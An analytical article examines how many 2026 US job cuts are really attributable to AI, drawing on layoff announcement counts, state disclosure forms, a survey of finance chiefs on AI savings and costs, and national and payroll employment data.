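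Challenger has tracked AI as a separate reason for job cuts since 2023. Fortune (2024) described the category as covering both jobs whose tasks AI had taken over and jobs cut to free up money for hiring people with AI experience. If a company closes its events team to pay for machine learning engineers, those cuts can count as AI layoffs even if AI does none of the team's work.

| | 2025 | January–November 2026 |
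|---|---|---|
| All announced cuts | 1,206,374 | 692,510 |
| Cuts attributed to AI | 54,836 | 142,393 |
| Other cuts | 1,151,538 | 550,117 |
| AI's share | 4.5% | 20.6% |

The 2025 figures come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *2025 Year-End Challenger Report* (2026). The 2026 total comes from Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*. The AI figure for the same period comes from Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026).

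There were 2.6 times as many AI layoffs in the first eleven months of 2026 as in the same months of 2025. AI's share of announced cuts more than quadrupled, partly because other cuts fell by about half. In 2025, the Trump administration's cost-cutting programme, DOGE, accounted for 293,753 announced cuts, mostly in the federal government. If total cuts had been the same in both eleven-month periods, AI layoffs would have made up 12% of the 2026 total.

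The monthly figures are also erratic, as subtracting the running totals that Challenger published during 2026 makes clear.

| Period in 2026 | Cuts attributed to AI | Monthly average | Share of all cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–May | 87,714 | 17,543 | 22% |
| June–July | 24,999 | 12,500 | 32% |
| August–October | 8,688 | 2,896 | 6% |
| November | 20,992 | 20,992 | 28% |

Even within the first of these periods, AI's share ranged from 7% in January to 40% in May, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2026). Swings this large, including the drop in August and the recovery in November, mostly reflect when a few large companies make announcements rather than changes in what AI systems can do.

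One announcement may explain most of November's jump. The consumer goods company Procter & Gamble said that month that it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20–30% by 2030, and named AI among its reasons. Consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts in November, and employers in Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, announced 15,790, up from 1,380 a year earlier. Blumenfeld doesn't give a figure for the company, but judging by these totals, its four-year plan seems to have entered the count in a single month. CME Group warns that the count doesn't separate near-term cuts from later ones.

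Layoffs made for several reasons cause a similar problem. *Human Resources Director* adds together the cuts attributed to AI and to economic conditions to explain 61% of November's total. This makes sense only if each cut is counted under one reason. A company that gives three reasons, including AI, for cutting 1,000 jobs could therefore add either 1,000 or nothing to the AI total.

Even if AI was the reason for all 142,393 cuts, they equal only about 0.09% of the nearly 160 million jobs on US payrolls. In Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026), Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour data company Lightcast, said there was no sign in the labour data of AI replacing workers "en masse".

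### New York's empty checkbox

Large employers in New York must give the state advance notice of mass layoffs. In March 2025 the state's labour department began asking on the notice form whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the cuts. An employer that answers yes must name the technology (The National Law Review, 2026).

In roughly the first year, more than 160 companies, including Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, filed notices, and none ticked the box, according to HR Grapevine's *WARN filings* (2026). *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) found that there were still no notices citing AI in December 2026. Yet in the first eleven months of that year, employers across the country publicly attributed one in five announced job cuts to AI.

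The form and the announcements can't both be accurate unless New York is very unusual. If one notice in five should have cited AI, the chance that none of 160 did is effectively zero. The true share of notices would be lower, because a few large employers account for many of the AI cuts. But even if it were one in fifty, the chance of finding none among 160 would be only about 4% (0.98^160).

Different incentives could explain this. A chief executive can make layoffs look like progress by telling investors about AI. The person who fills in a government form gains nothing by ticking the box and may invite questions from regulators, unions or lawyers. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer interviewed by Giella, adds that companies lack clear guidance on what counts and whether they have to answer, and that without it the checkbox will mean little.

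The count of zero is therefore poor evidence that AI has replaced nobody in New York. But an employer that publicly credits AI with replacing staff and leaves the box empty has either exaggerated in public or left something out on the form.

Other states are trying similar rules. Connecticut's took effect in October 2026. Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026) reports that California's governor signed a law on 30 September requiring employers to disclose when AI or other automation causes a mass layoff. The law also requires the state to publish quarterly totals. KQED's *California Will Soon Require Employers to State It Plainly* (2026) gives its starting date as 1 January, while Giella gives July 2027. These laws will produce more data, but employers will still decide whether AI caused a layoff.

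### Why the counts can be too high

The research firm Oxford Economics suspects that some companies "dress up layoffs as a good news story" for investors, according to Fortune (2026). Block's share price shows how much investors can reward such news, although they may have welcomed the lower costs whatever the reason.

It is also suspicious that companies blamed AI for 54,836 job cuts in 2025 and tariffs for only 7,908, despite large increases in US tariffs. Economists cited in Human Resources Director's *US firms accused of 'AI‑washing' job cuts* found that hard to believe. Companies may prefer not to criticise the government's trade policy in public. But the gap can't show how many of the AI cuts were mislabelled, because companies could have put tariff-related cuts under "economic conditions".

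Other companies are honest about AI's role but cut jobs before AI can do the work. Forrester wrote in January 2026 that many companies announcing AI layoffs had no mature, tested system to take over. Forrester advises many large employers, so this is useful evidence, but its clients are not a random sample, and companies that lacked a system in January may have one working by December. Procter & Gamble, for example, has until 2030 to develop the automation it is counting on.

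A company can also cut staff to pay for AI without expecting AI to do their work. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm that produces the count, told CBS News (2026) that AI was taking the money for those roles, whether or not it was replacing the individual jobs. Oracle, a software company spending heavily on data centres, cut 21,000 jobs in 2026 because of increased investment in AI, according to The Irish Times (2026). One former employee told the newspaper that the company had pressed staff to use AI and was training their replacement. Payroll may fall just as much in either case, but the saving counts towards the agent share only if AI takes over the work.

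Magrini advises companies to start from a specific business problem and measure whether AI solves it better than the existing method. By that standard, an announcement that names the work, the AI system and the result is more credible than one that gives only a number of jobs. Klarna and Salesforce meet this standard reasonably well. Commonwealth Bank named all three, which allowed the union to show that the stated result was wrong. Block gave only a number of jobs and a general belief about AI.

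### Why the counts can be too low

Companies can also replace people without announcing it. In 2024 Andy Challenger said his firm was "certainly undercounting" AI layoffs, because companies wanted to avoid the weeks of headlines that followed any mention of AI. Employers have clearly become more willing to cite AI since then, so his argument is weaker for 2026.

Attrition is a bigger gap in layoff counts. Klarna shrank largely by not replacing people who left, and Salesforce stopped filling some support vacancies. Neither approach requires a layoff notice. Klarna's contractors might have appeared in a layoff count, but under their own names and probably with "lost contract" as the reason. Amazon plans to avoid hiring 160,000 warehouse workers, which is more than all the job cuts attributed to AI that were announced in the United States in the first eleven months of 2026. Those avoided hires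 would not count toward Challenger's total or New York's.

British executives in the study by Yotzov and colleagues expected about two-thirds of AI's effect on jobs to come from hiring fewer people, which means about two unfilled posts for every layoff.

| Assumption about Challenger's 142,393 AI cuts | Layoffs caused by AI | Unfilled posts | Total | Share of US jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All are real | 142,393 | 284,786 | 427,179 | 0.27% |
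| Half are real | 71,197 | 142,393 | 213,590 | 0.13% |
| One in ten is real | 14,239 | 28,479 | 42,718 | 0.03% |

The British ratio may not apply to the United States, and some of the announced cuts won't happen for years. Announcements also leave out many small employers. But even if every announced cut is counted as real, the total would reach 1% of US jobs only if companies also left about ten posts unfilled for each one they cut.

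### Forrester's forecast that half of the layoffs will be reversed

In its predictions for 2026, Forrester forecast that companies would quietly reverse half of the layoffs they had attributed to AI, often by hiring people abroad or at much lower pay. It also reported that 55% of employers regretted laying off workers because of AI. In February 2026, Gartner similarly forecast that by 2027, half of the companies that cut customer service staff because of AI would rehire people to do similar work under different job titles.

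These forecasts deserve the same scrutiny as forecasts of job losses. Forrester's would mean rehiring for about 27,400 jobs, half of the AI cuts announced in 2025. But nobody keeps a register that links laid-off workers to replacements hired years later in another country, so no one will notice if companies rehire quietly. Gartner's forecast is easier to fulfil because it counts companies rather than jobs. A company that dismissed 500 people and rehired five could count towards it.

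A manager's regret about a layoff is weak evidence that the company reversed it, because the manager may regret how it was run and still not want the staff back. Visier, a workforce analytics company, found in 2025 that employers had rehired only about 5% of the workers they had laid off. This figure covers layoffs for any reason and counts only people who returned to the same employer, so it would exclude the replacement in Manila. But it suggests that employers rarely undo a layoff by bringing back the same people.

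The company cases partly support Forrester. Commonwealth Bank reversed all of its cuts, but these covered 45 jobs, and the reduction at Salesforce was almost 90 times as large. Klarna resumed hiring people, so a tally of companies would count it as a reversal, even though its AI was taking on more work at the same time.

Rehiring also doesn't eliminate the savings if the new workers cost less. If a company lays off 100 people who each cost $60,000 a year, says that AI will replace them, and later hires 50 people abroad at $25,000 each, its annual cost for these workers still falls from $6 million to $1.25 million.

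| Source of saving (invented example) | Calculation | Annual saving |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that stayed empty | 50 × $60,000 | $3.00 million |
| Posts refilled abroad at lower pay | 50 × $35,000 | $1.75 million |
| **Total payroll saving** | | **$4.75 million** |

This company would match Forrester's forecast exactly and keep 79% of the payroll saving it had announced. Of the $4.75 million it kept, at most $3 million could come from agents, before subtracting the cost of the AI, and the other $1.75 million would come from moving work abroad.

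## Where companies' savings from AI come from

Layoff announcements don't show how AI's savings on staff compare with its savings on everything else. The best data come from *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), which reports a survey of 734 senior finance executives at US firms. The researchers, from Duke University and the Federal Reserve Banks of Atlanta and Richmond, asked separately how AI affects the number of employees, the labour cost per worker and other operating costs.

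### What 734 finance chiefs expected

Most of the answers (602) came from a quarterly survey panel of finance chiefs, according to the study's *Internet Appendix to “Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce”* (2026). The panel answered in November and December 2025. Another 132 executives, recruited through professional networks and Duke's alumni, had answered by mid-January. The panel's response rate was 24%, or 45% counting only members who had taken part in the previous two years. The median firm had 118 employees, and about 22% had at least 500, the researchers' threshold for a large firm.

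Baslandze and colleagues estimated the effect on the whole economy by weighting the answers to match the US mix of industries and firm sizes, then giving more weight to firms with more employees. On that basis, finance chiefs expected AI to reduce employment by less than 0.4% in 2026, or about 502,000 jobs.

| Sector | Expected change in jobs due to AI, 2026 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
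| Manufacturing and construction | −57,665 | −124,403 to +9,072 |
| Low-skill services | −61,638 | −209,484 to +86,208 |
| High-skill services | −271,290 | −443,692 to −98,888 |
| Finance | −111,243 | −148,024 to −74,462 |
| **Total** | **−501,836** | **−741,394 to −262,279** |

The interval reflects the uncertainty from surveying a sample of firms, but not the chance that finance chiefs are wrong about AI, which is probably the bigger risk. The total roughly fits the highest estimate based on Challenger's layoff count, about 427,000 jobs. But both figures depend on executives' judgement of what AI caused, so they could be wrong in the same direction.

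Large firms expected AI to reduce their staff by 0.70% on average, while small firms expected it to increase theirs by 0.08%. When asked which roles AI had replaced or would replace, 44% of firms named some, 50% said none and 6% were unsure. The firms that named roles expected to lose only 0.55% of their employees in 2026.

Office and administrative jobs were the most exposed. Firms mentioned AI replacing this kind of work twice as often as enhancing it. On average, 19% of their employees were in routine clerical jobs, and they expected that share to fall by about 2.2 percentage points by 2028. Firms weren't asked how much of this change AI would cause, so some of the fall may have other causes. But firms that were investing in AI expected a fall 3.2 points larger than firms that were not.

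### How much of the saving comes from fewer staff

Large firms expected AI to lower three kinds of cost in 2026. They expected 0.70% fewer employees, a 0.28% lower labour cost per worker, and 0.32% lower operating costs other than labour. These percentages apply to different amounts of money, so their relative importance depends on the payroll share, which is the part of a company's operating costs that goes on employing people:

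- **saving from fewer staff = 0.70% × payroll share**
- **saving from lower cost per worker = 0.28% × payroll share**
- **saving on other costs = 0.32% × (1 − payroll share)**

Cutting staff accounts for more than half of the total savings only if the payroll share is above about 43% (0.32 ÷ 0.74). A hypothetical firm with 1,000 employees who each cost $100,000 a year has a payroll of $100 million.

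| Annual saving due to AI (invented firm) | Payroll is 30% of operating costs | Payroll is 50% of operating costs |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer staff | $700,000 | $700,000 |
| Lower cost per worker | $280,000 | $280,000 |
| Lower other costs | $747,000 | $320,000 |
| **Total** | **$1,727,000** | **$1,300,000** |
| **Share from fewer staff** | **41%** | **54%** |
| **Share from payroll as a whole** | **57%** | **75%** |

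The last two rows correspond to different forecasts. A payroll share of only about 25% is required for most savings to come from lower payroll, as Morgan Stanley forecasts, but 43% is required for most to come from employing fewer people. A consultancy could easily exceed both thresholds because it spends most of its money on staff, while a supermarket, which spends most of its money on goods, could fall below both.

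Baslandze and colleagues asked each firm for its labour costs and its spending on materials and services so they could calculate real payroll shares to replace these invented ones. They have not published that calculation.

The result is also sensitive to the 0.70% figure. *How Might AI Change the Workplace?* (2026), an earlier summary by the same researchers, put the expected cut at large firms at 0.8%, which would lower the threshold from 43% to about 38% if the other two figures stayed the same. Executives chose from ranges such as "1 to 5%", and the researchers counted every answer in that range as 3%. If 23% of large firms had picked that range for job cuts and the rest had expected no change, the average would be 0.70%. But if each of those firms meant 1%, the average cut would be 0.23%, and staff cuts could not account for most of the savings at any payroll share. If each meant 5%,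 the threshold would fall to about 27%. The researchers also counted changes smaller than 1% as zero, which matters when the averages are below 1%.

The calculation also assumes that the people who leave cost as much as the average employee. Firms mostly expected to lose clerical workers, who tend to earn less. If the departing workers cost 70% of the average, having fewer staff would account for only half of the payroll saving (0.49% of payroll out of 0.98%). The rest would have to come from spending less on the people who remain. Having fewer staff would then account for at most half of all savings, even at a firm whose only cost is payroll.

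However, the figures are simple averages across roughly 160 large firms, so a company with 600 employees counts as much as one with 60,000. Expected job cuts were deeper at larger firms, so having fewer staff might account for a larger share of the savings if the average were weighted by money.

All of these savings were forecasts. Large firms reported almost no savings from AI for 2025. They said it had reduced employment by 0.01% and labour cost per worker by 0.03%, and had raised other operating costs by 0.03%. Small firms expected AI to add a few jobs in 2026, so they didn't expect to save on headcount that year.

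The survey also leaves out cost-cutting unrelated to AI. If the invented firm saved another $1 million by moving to a cheaper office, the share of its savings from AI-related staff cuts would drop to 26% with the lower payroll share and 30% with the higher. Firms often reduce staff for reasons other than AI, too. In the same quarterly survey in early 2026, 58.6% of firms that were laying off workers or leaving posts empty cited financial constraints, according to the Richmond Fed's *CFO Outlook Holds Up Despite Continued Tariff Concerns, Uncertainty* (2026).

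### Cutting labour costs and raising productivity

Firms rated their reasons for investing in AI on a scale from 0 (not important) to 4 (extremely important). Making production more efficient averaged 2.9, reducing labour costs 2.0 and reducing other costs 1.8. These ratings can understate the interest in smaller workforces, because a firm may become more efficient by doing the same work with fewer people. Firms that rated efficiency as very important expected 2026 employment growth to be 0.6 percentage points lower than other AI investors with otherwise similar motives did.

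Baslandze and colleagues then tested which motives for investing in AI were associated with higher productivity, measured by the effect firms expected AI to have on revenue per employee. Firms that invested to develop or improve products expected 1.2 percentage points more productivity growth in 2026 than firms that gave this motive little weight. For firms that invested to reach or serve customers better, the difference was 1.1 points. A strong wish to cut labour costs had no detectable link with productivity, but it was associated with employment growth about one point lower.

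This result is weaker for large employers, which matter most to a forecast of job losses, although it is often quoted as showing that AI's benefits don't come from cutting staff. When the researchers gave more weight to firms with more employees, those that stressed labour costs expected 2.2 points more productivity growth in 2026, though there was no such link for 2025. Labour cost-cutting was therefore not robustly linked to productivity, but the result doesn't show that it made no difference at large firms.

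Revenue per employee is also a poor measure of savings, because it can rise without any cost falling. Large firms expected AI to raise their revenue by 1.83% in 2026. Suppose the invented firm with the 30% payroll share has sales of $370 million. AI would then add about $6.8 million in sales, compared with $1.7 million in savings. If the firm kept a quarter of the extra sales as profit, it would gain about as much from growth as from all its cost-cutting. A company can therefore get a good return from AI without replacing anyone, and a forecast about where savings come from covers only part of that return.

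### Savings on suppliers

The MIT report that Axios cited on outsourcing, *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), supports a different forecast, that companies will save mostly by spending less on outside suppliers. In the first half of 2025, the researchers interviewed people from 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders and reviewed more than 300 public AI projects. The most successful companies saved $2–10 million a year by ending contracts for customer service and document processing. They also spent 30% less on outside agencies for creative work and content, and one type of project saved $1 million a year on outsourced risk checks for financial services. The researchers wrote that these gains came "without material workforce reduction".

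They also reported that AI had displaced 5–20% of customer support and administrative processing work at some companies, and that executives were reluctant to discuss layoffs. The displacement could have had little effect on the companies' own staff if contractors' employees had done most of that work. But the executives' reluctance makes their accounts weak evidence that few of their own staff were affected.

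The report's savings figures come from the best cases in a small group of organisations willing to talk, so they don't show what a typical company saves. Challapally and colleagues describe several of their numbers as only "directionally accurate". Their project also develops infrastructure for AI agents, and they urge companies to buy systems that learn and remember. That interest is a reason for caution about their success stories, though it doesn't explain why they would understate job losses.

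In the survey of finance chiefs, savings from replacing a contractor's call-centre staff with AI would normally appear under other operating costs. At the invented firm with a payroll share of 30%, cuts to those costs made up 43% of the savings. If half of that came from replacing contractors' staff, using fewer people inside and outside the firm would account for about 62% of the savings, compared with 41% from the firm's own payroll alone. The forecast would then be right that most of the savings came from replacing human work, but wrong that most came from the company's own payroll.

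McKinsey ran a more recent survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries in May and June 2026, reported in *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026). Among respondents whose organisations used AI in supply chain management, 41% said it had reduced costs there. The figure was 38% for service operations, which include customer service, and 37% for manufacturing. Most of those reductions were 10% or less.

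A supply chain team might save money by needing fewer planners, but also by holding less stock or booking cheaper transport. McKinsey's published results don't separate these savings, so knowing which department saved money isn't enough to know which cost fell.

They do suggest that many companies profit from AI without shrinking. Thirty-seven per cent of respondents said AI had contributed to their organisation's operating profit, while 14% of those at organisations using AI said it had contributed to a smaller workforce. Even if everyone who reported a smaller workforce also reported a profit from AI, about three in five of those reporting a profit would not have reported a smaller workforce. However, the answer options counted any change under 3% as "little or no change", so those three in five could include respondents whose companies cut 2% of their staff. A 2% cut is well above what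 the average large firm in the US survey expected.

Tinkoff and colleagues also found that agents can save a company money without replacing its staff. In their survey, 32% of respondents said their organisations had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because coding agents could help build it in-house. The supplier then loses a sale, and the company's own developers may have more to do. The net saving is smaller than the licence fee, since the company has to maintain the new software and pay for the agents.

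### What the AI itself costs

Finance chiefs expected to spend a median of $258 per employee on AI in 2026 at large firms and $357 at small firms. More than half of the money went on subscriptions, services and training, and relatively little on hardware.

At $258 per employee, AI would cost the invented firm of 1,000 employees $258,000 a year. Suppose agents took over the work of everyone who left, and the firm subtracted the whole AI bill from the payroll saving. Agents would then account for 30% of savings with the lower payroll share ($442,000 ÷ $1,469,000) and 42% with the higher one ($442,000 ÷ $1,042,000). For agents to account for half, payroll would have to make up about 66% of operating costs instead of 43%.

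That is a harsh way to divide the bill, because some of the AI spending also produces the other savings or helps to win customers. If the firm divided the bill in proportion to the savings, the shares would not change. Finance chiefs may also have already included AI subscriptions when they estimated the effect on other operating costs, in which case subtracting the bill from total savings would count it twice.

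Small firms have a smaller margin between expected savings and planned AI spending. If each employee costs $100,000, the expected 0.36% fall in labour cost per worker is worth $360, almost the same as the median small firm planned to spend on AI per employee. This comparison is rough because it mixes average savings with median spending. A few companies spend far more than the median, so dividing the survey's average AI budget ($8.3 million) by the average number of employees (2,714) gives a much higher figure, about $3,060 per employee.

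AI bills have also been hard to predict. Cawley (2026) reported in *Over half of businesses admit they're facing significantly higher AI costs* that bills had risen even though the price of each token, the unit of text AI companies charge for, had fallen. According to McKinsey's researchers, this is because companies' use of tokens has grown faster than the price has dropped. An agent that plans, calls software tools and checks its own work can use many times more tokens than a chatbot answering one question. At the invented firm, an AI bill 2.7 times the original would cancel out the saving from fewer staff.

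About one in five respondents to McKinsey's survey said operating costs had limited their organisation's use of AI. Yet 60% expected to invest more over the next year. Finance departments may also notice an overrun too late to stop it. Deloitte's *North American CFOs cite AI cost-governance gaps in third-quarter 2026 survey* (2026) reports that most organisations would need at least several business days to pause their use of AI if costs exceeded approved limits.

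Gartner's results look even worse for forecasts of large savings. Kelly (2026), in *‘Organizations will not generate cost savings from AI at this point’*, reported that only 3% of organisations had achieved their "desired cost savings" through productivity gains, and that more than a third of AI projects had gone over budget. A company that hoped to save 20% and saved 10% would not be in the 3%, so the finding shows that most companies saved less than they hoped through productivity gains, not that 97% saved nothing. It also leaves out savings from other sources. Even so, 85% planned to spend more on AI, according to TechSpot's *Gartner says only 3% of organizations are getting AI cost savings* (2026).

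### Job cuts that pay for AI

The median large firm in the survey of finance chiefs expected to spend $300,000 on AI in 2026, the cost of three employees at $100,000 each. Gartner found that companies fund many AI projects by cutting staff, but at this level of spending a typical firm may need to cut only a few jobs.

Technology companies that build data centres are in a different position because they need billions of dollars for construction and equipment. EMARKETER's *AI helped cut costs in 2025 but may hurt future leadership pipelines* argues that rising spending on chips, servers and other infrastructure puts pressure on them to cut elsewhere. Oracle linked 21,000 job cuts to its investment in AI, and observers suspected a similar motive at Amazon.

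A hypothetical software company closes a product line and lays off the 5,000 people who worked on it. Each cost $200,000 a year, so payroll falls by $1 billion a year. The company then spends $10 billion on data centres, where it runs AI models for outside customers. AI agents have not replaced the laid-off staff, because the company no longer does the work those people did.

One way to tell the two kinds of cut apart is to ask what would happen if the company cancelled the data centres. It could then afford to reopen the product line, and would need people to run it. If an agent had instead taken over the work of 5,000 customer service staff, the company would still not need those staff after cancelling the data centres, as long as it could rent the computing power to run the agent.

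This company also costs more to run, despite the layoffs. If the data centres last five years, they add $2 billion a year to its costs, before electricity, while the smaller payroll saves $1 billion, so annual costs rise by at least $1 billion. The company may still make a profit if customers pay enough to use the data centres, but that profit would come from sales rather than savings.

A real company could easily do both. Some of the 5,000 might have been programmers whose work coding agents now do for other products. If agents took over the work of 1,000 of them, they would account for $200 million of the payroll saving, a fifth of the announced total, before subtracting the cost of running them. An outsider could calculate the agents' share only if the company disclosed how much of the former employees' work went to agents, to remaining staff and to contractors, and how much it dropped.

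## What employment statistics show so far

National statistics record how many people employers hire, lay off and pay, regardless of the reasons companies give. In late 2026 the US figures show very few layoffs, slow hiring and low unemployment.

### The latest US totals

| US measure | Latest figure | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Layoffs and discharges, October 2026 | 1% of jobs | 1% in September |
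| Hires, October | 3.4% of jobs | 3.4% in September |
| Job openings rate, October | 4.6% | 4.0% in December 2025 |
| Unemployment rate, November | 4.0% | 4.5% a year earlier |
| Change in payroll jobs, November | −6,000 | About +90,000 expected |
| New claims for unemployment benefit, last week of November | 181,000 | 228,000 in early November 2025 |

*White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026) provides the October figures, and *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (Carbonaro, 2026) provides the November job figures. The benefit claims come from ABC News' *US unemployment claims tumble to 181,000, lowest since 1969* (2026). The US had fewer than half as many payroll jobs in 1969 as it has now, so claims are even lower relative to the workforce. An economist at the financial firm Jefferies warned that seasonal adjustments make the claims data unreliable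 in the weeks around Thanksgiving. But claims stayed at or below 230,000 in every week of 2026.

The loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs in November surprised forecasters, and the government also removed 78,000 jobs from its earlier counts for September and October (PBS News, *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November*, 2026). In *Six Takeaways from the November Jobs Report* (Baker, 2026), the economist Dean Baker plays down the loss because the figure is the difference between two counts of roughly 160 million jobs, so a small loss means much the same as a small gain. Because there is almost no net immigration, he puts the underlying trend at only 30,000–60,000 new jobs a month.

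Employers had added an average of 86,000 jobs a month in 2026 before the revisions and November's loss, which lowered the average to about 71,000. The average in 2025 was 9,700, so job growth picked up in the same year that AI agents improved most.

Low unemployment can make the job market look stronger than it is, because the rate also falls when people stop looking for work. A bank economist told Carbonaro that the economy needs fewer new jobs to keep unemployment steady because the workforce is ageing and immigration is lower. The employment rate for people of prime working age, usually 25 to 54, is largely unaffected by retirement. Smith (2026) reports in *AI keeps stubbornly refusing to take our jobs* that this rate is close to its all-time high. However, it leaves out most people looking for their first job.

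Pay data are weaker evidence. Average hourly earnings rose by 3.0% over the year to November, the slowest pace since May 2021 and less than inflation of nearly 4%. That could mean employers need workers less. But Baker compares the latest three months with the previous three and gets an annual rate of 3.6%, so pay growth may be recovering.

### What the totals can hide

US employers laid off or discharged about 1.6 million people in September. Job cuts that companies publicly attributed to AI averaged about 13,000 a month in the first eleven months of 2026, less than 1% of the September total. If those cuts doubled, the layoff rate would still round to 1%.

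Companies can also shrink quickly without laying anyone off. About 2.1% of US workers quit their jobs in October. A company that lost staff at that rate and hired nobody would be about 22% smaller after a year (1 − 0.979^12). Some companies could therefore be making large staff cuts even while the layoff rate is low. Cuts on that scale can't be happening across the whole economy, though, because employers hired 5.4 million people in September and total employment has grown.

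Benefit claims are even less informative about new graduates. People generally need a record of earnings to claim unemployment benefit, so if a bank cancels its graduate intake, the graduates it would have hired don't show up in the claims.

Figures for single industries can show job losses that don't appear in the totals. Baker looked at the industries where he expected AI to have the greatest effect.

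| Industry | Change in jobs, year to November 2026 | Percentage change |
|---|---|---|
| Motion pictures | −15,900 | −4.9% |
| Publishing | −14,500 | −1.6% |
| Insurance | −77,200 | −2.6% |
| Professional, scientific and technical services | +103,600 | +1.0% |

He concludes that AI's effect is still "largely invisible" in the jobs data. Film and publishing companies have been merging, which also reduces employment. He thinks insurance is the only major sector where AI could plausibly have caused substantial job losses. Insurance employment has fallen for 13 months in a row, but the jobs lost over the year equal only about 0.05% of US payrolls.

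Even in insurance the evidence is mixed. Job openings in finance and insurance rose by 162,000 in October, and Irwin notes that much of that month's increase came from white-collar fields that seem especially vulnerable to AI. The figure includes banks and other financial firms and counts openings rather than hires, so it doesn't show that insurers have started recruiting again.

Workers report more job losses to AI than company announcements suggest. *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,250 US workers that the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned in summer 2026. About 3% said they had lost a job because of AI since 2023, and about 6% said they had got a job that didn't exist before AI.

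Three percent of 160 million jobs would be 4.8 million losses, or roughly 110,000 a month. That is more than eight times the monthly average of announced AI cuts, but still only about 7% of all layoffs. The estimate is based on fewer than 40 respondents who blamed AI for losing their job, and they may not know why their employer let them go. If 2% of all respondents blamed AI wrongly, two-thirds of the 3% would be error. The survey also can't count people whom employers would have hired without AI.

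### Young workers in exposed jobs

Payroll records provide the clearest sign that AI may already be reducing employment, but only among people at the start of their careers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses data from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms. Its main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5–5 million full-time employees a month. Payroll data record whom firms employ, whereas job advertisements may be a less reliable measure of hiring because AI may lead firms to advertise jobs they have less intention of filling.

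The researchers sorted occupations into five groups, mainly by the exposure ratings of Eloundou and colleagues. They compared people in the two most exposed groups with those of the same age in the three least exposed.

| Workers aged 22–25 | November 2022 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two most exposed groups | 100 | 89 |
| Three least exposed groups | 100 | 110 |

If employment in the exposed jobs had kept pace with the other jobs, it would also have reached 110. It reached 89 instead, which is 19% lower (1 − 89/110). Only about half of the gap comes from a fall in exposed jobs, and the rest from growth in the other jobs.

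Many people still quote the 16% figure from an earlier version of the study. It isn't comparable with the new figure because only the earlier one adjusts for changes in each firm's overall employment. Without that adjustment, the gap was 15% in July 2025 and grew by four percentage points over the next eleven months.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no such gap among experienced workers. Employment of people aged 35–49 grew by about 10% in the two most exposed groups. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed group grew by 4%, compared with 6% for the whole sample. The researchers therefore see no evidence of widespread displacement.

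The jobs affected would be a small share of the workforce. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which updates the main results every month, people aged 22–25 held 7.4% of the jobs in its sample in November 2022. About 57% of them worked in the two most exposed groups. If AI caused the whole 21-point difference in growth, and firms hired no older people to fill the missing jobs, the shortfall would equal about 0.9% of all jobs (21% × 57% × 7.4%). The effect on payroll would probably be smaller still, because new recruits usually earn less than average.

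The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people for exposed jobs. Resignations and dismissals together fell at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed. British executives likewise told Yotzov and colleagues that they expected their firms to make most AI-related cuts by hiring less. Base pay has barely adjusted, so employers seem to have cut the number of junior posts rather than the pay for them.

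The Stanford Digital Economy Lab dashboard also shows this pattern within particular occupations. Among software developers and customer service representatives, employment fell substantially for the youngest workers but grew for older ones. Employment trends for stock clerks, who are less exposed to AI, differed little by age. Employment grew more for young home health aides, whose work involves physical care, than for older aides.

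Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records of how people use Claude to separate occupations where AI mostly does the task from those where it mostly helps the worker. Employment of 22–25-year-olds grew about ten percentage points less in occupations where the share of AI use that automated tasks was one standard deviation higher. Use that helped workers was not linked to employment losses, and was associated with slightly faster employment growth for people over 40.

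This is some of the most direct evidence connecting AI use to headcount, but Claude's users are not typical of the workforce. Yin and Ogut found that correcting for this difference can greatly change estimates based on the same kind of records.

The age difference may exist because AI is best at knowledge that people have written down. A new accountant has learned mostly from textbooks and set procedures, while a senior one also knows which client tends to hide bad news. The researchers found that employment fell among young workers in jobs that depend on written knowledge and grew among experienced workers in jobs that depend on practice.

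### How much of the gap AI explains

The Stanford researchers present these results as descriptive, not as an estimate of AI's effect. They tested several other explanations by comparing the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, at firms present in the data since 2018.

| What the comparison accounts for | Difference in job growth, ages 22–25 |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | −17.9 points |
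| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points |
| Working from home | −15.2 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 points |
| All three | −8.0 points |

Interest rates explain almost none of the difference, and working from home explains little. Accounting for education cuts the estimate by about half. With all three factors included, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −19 to +3 points, so the remaining difference could be due to chance.

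The education result has two possible explanations. Something unrelated to AI may have reduced demand for young graduates, many of whom work in exposed jobs. Or AI may have reduced that demand, in which case accounting for education removes part of AI's effect. The researchers found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, which favours the second explanation but doesn't prove it.

The timing also fits poorly with an explanation based only on AI. Exposed and less exposed jobs diverged during the pandemic, before ChatGPT existed, but had returned to roughly their earlier relative position by November 2022. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab notes that with the fullest set of controls, the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024, and that other factors probably caused the earlier falls. A general hiring slowdown could also hurt exposed occupations more, because their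 recruits tend to be graduates who start work at 22 or later.

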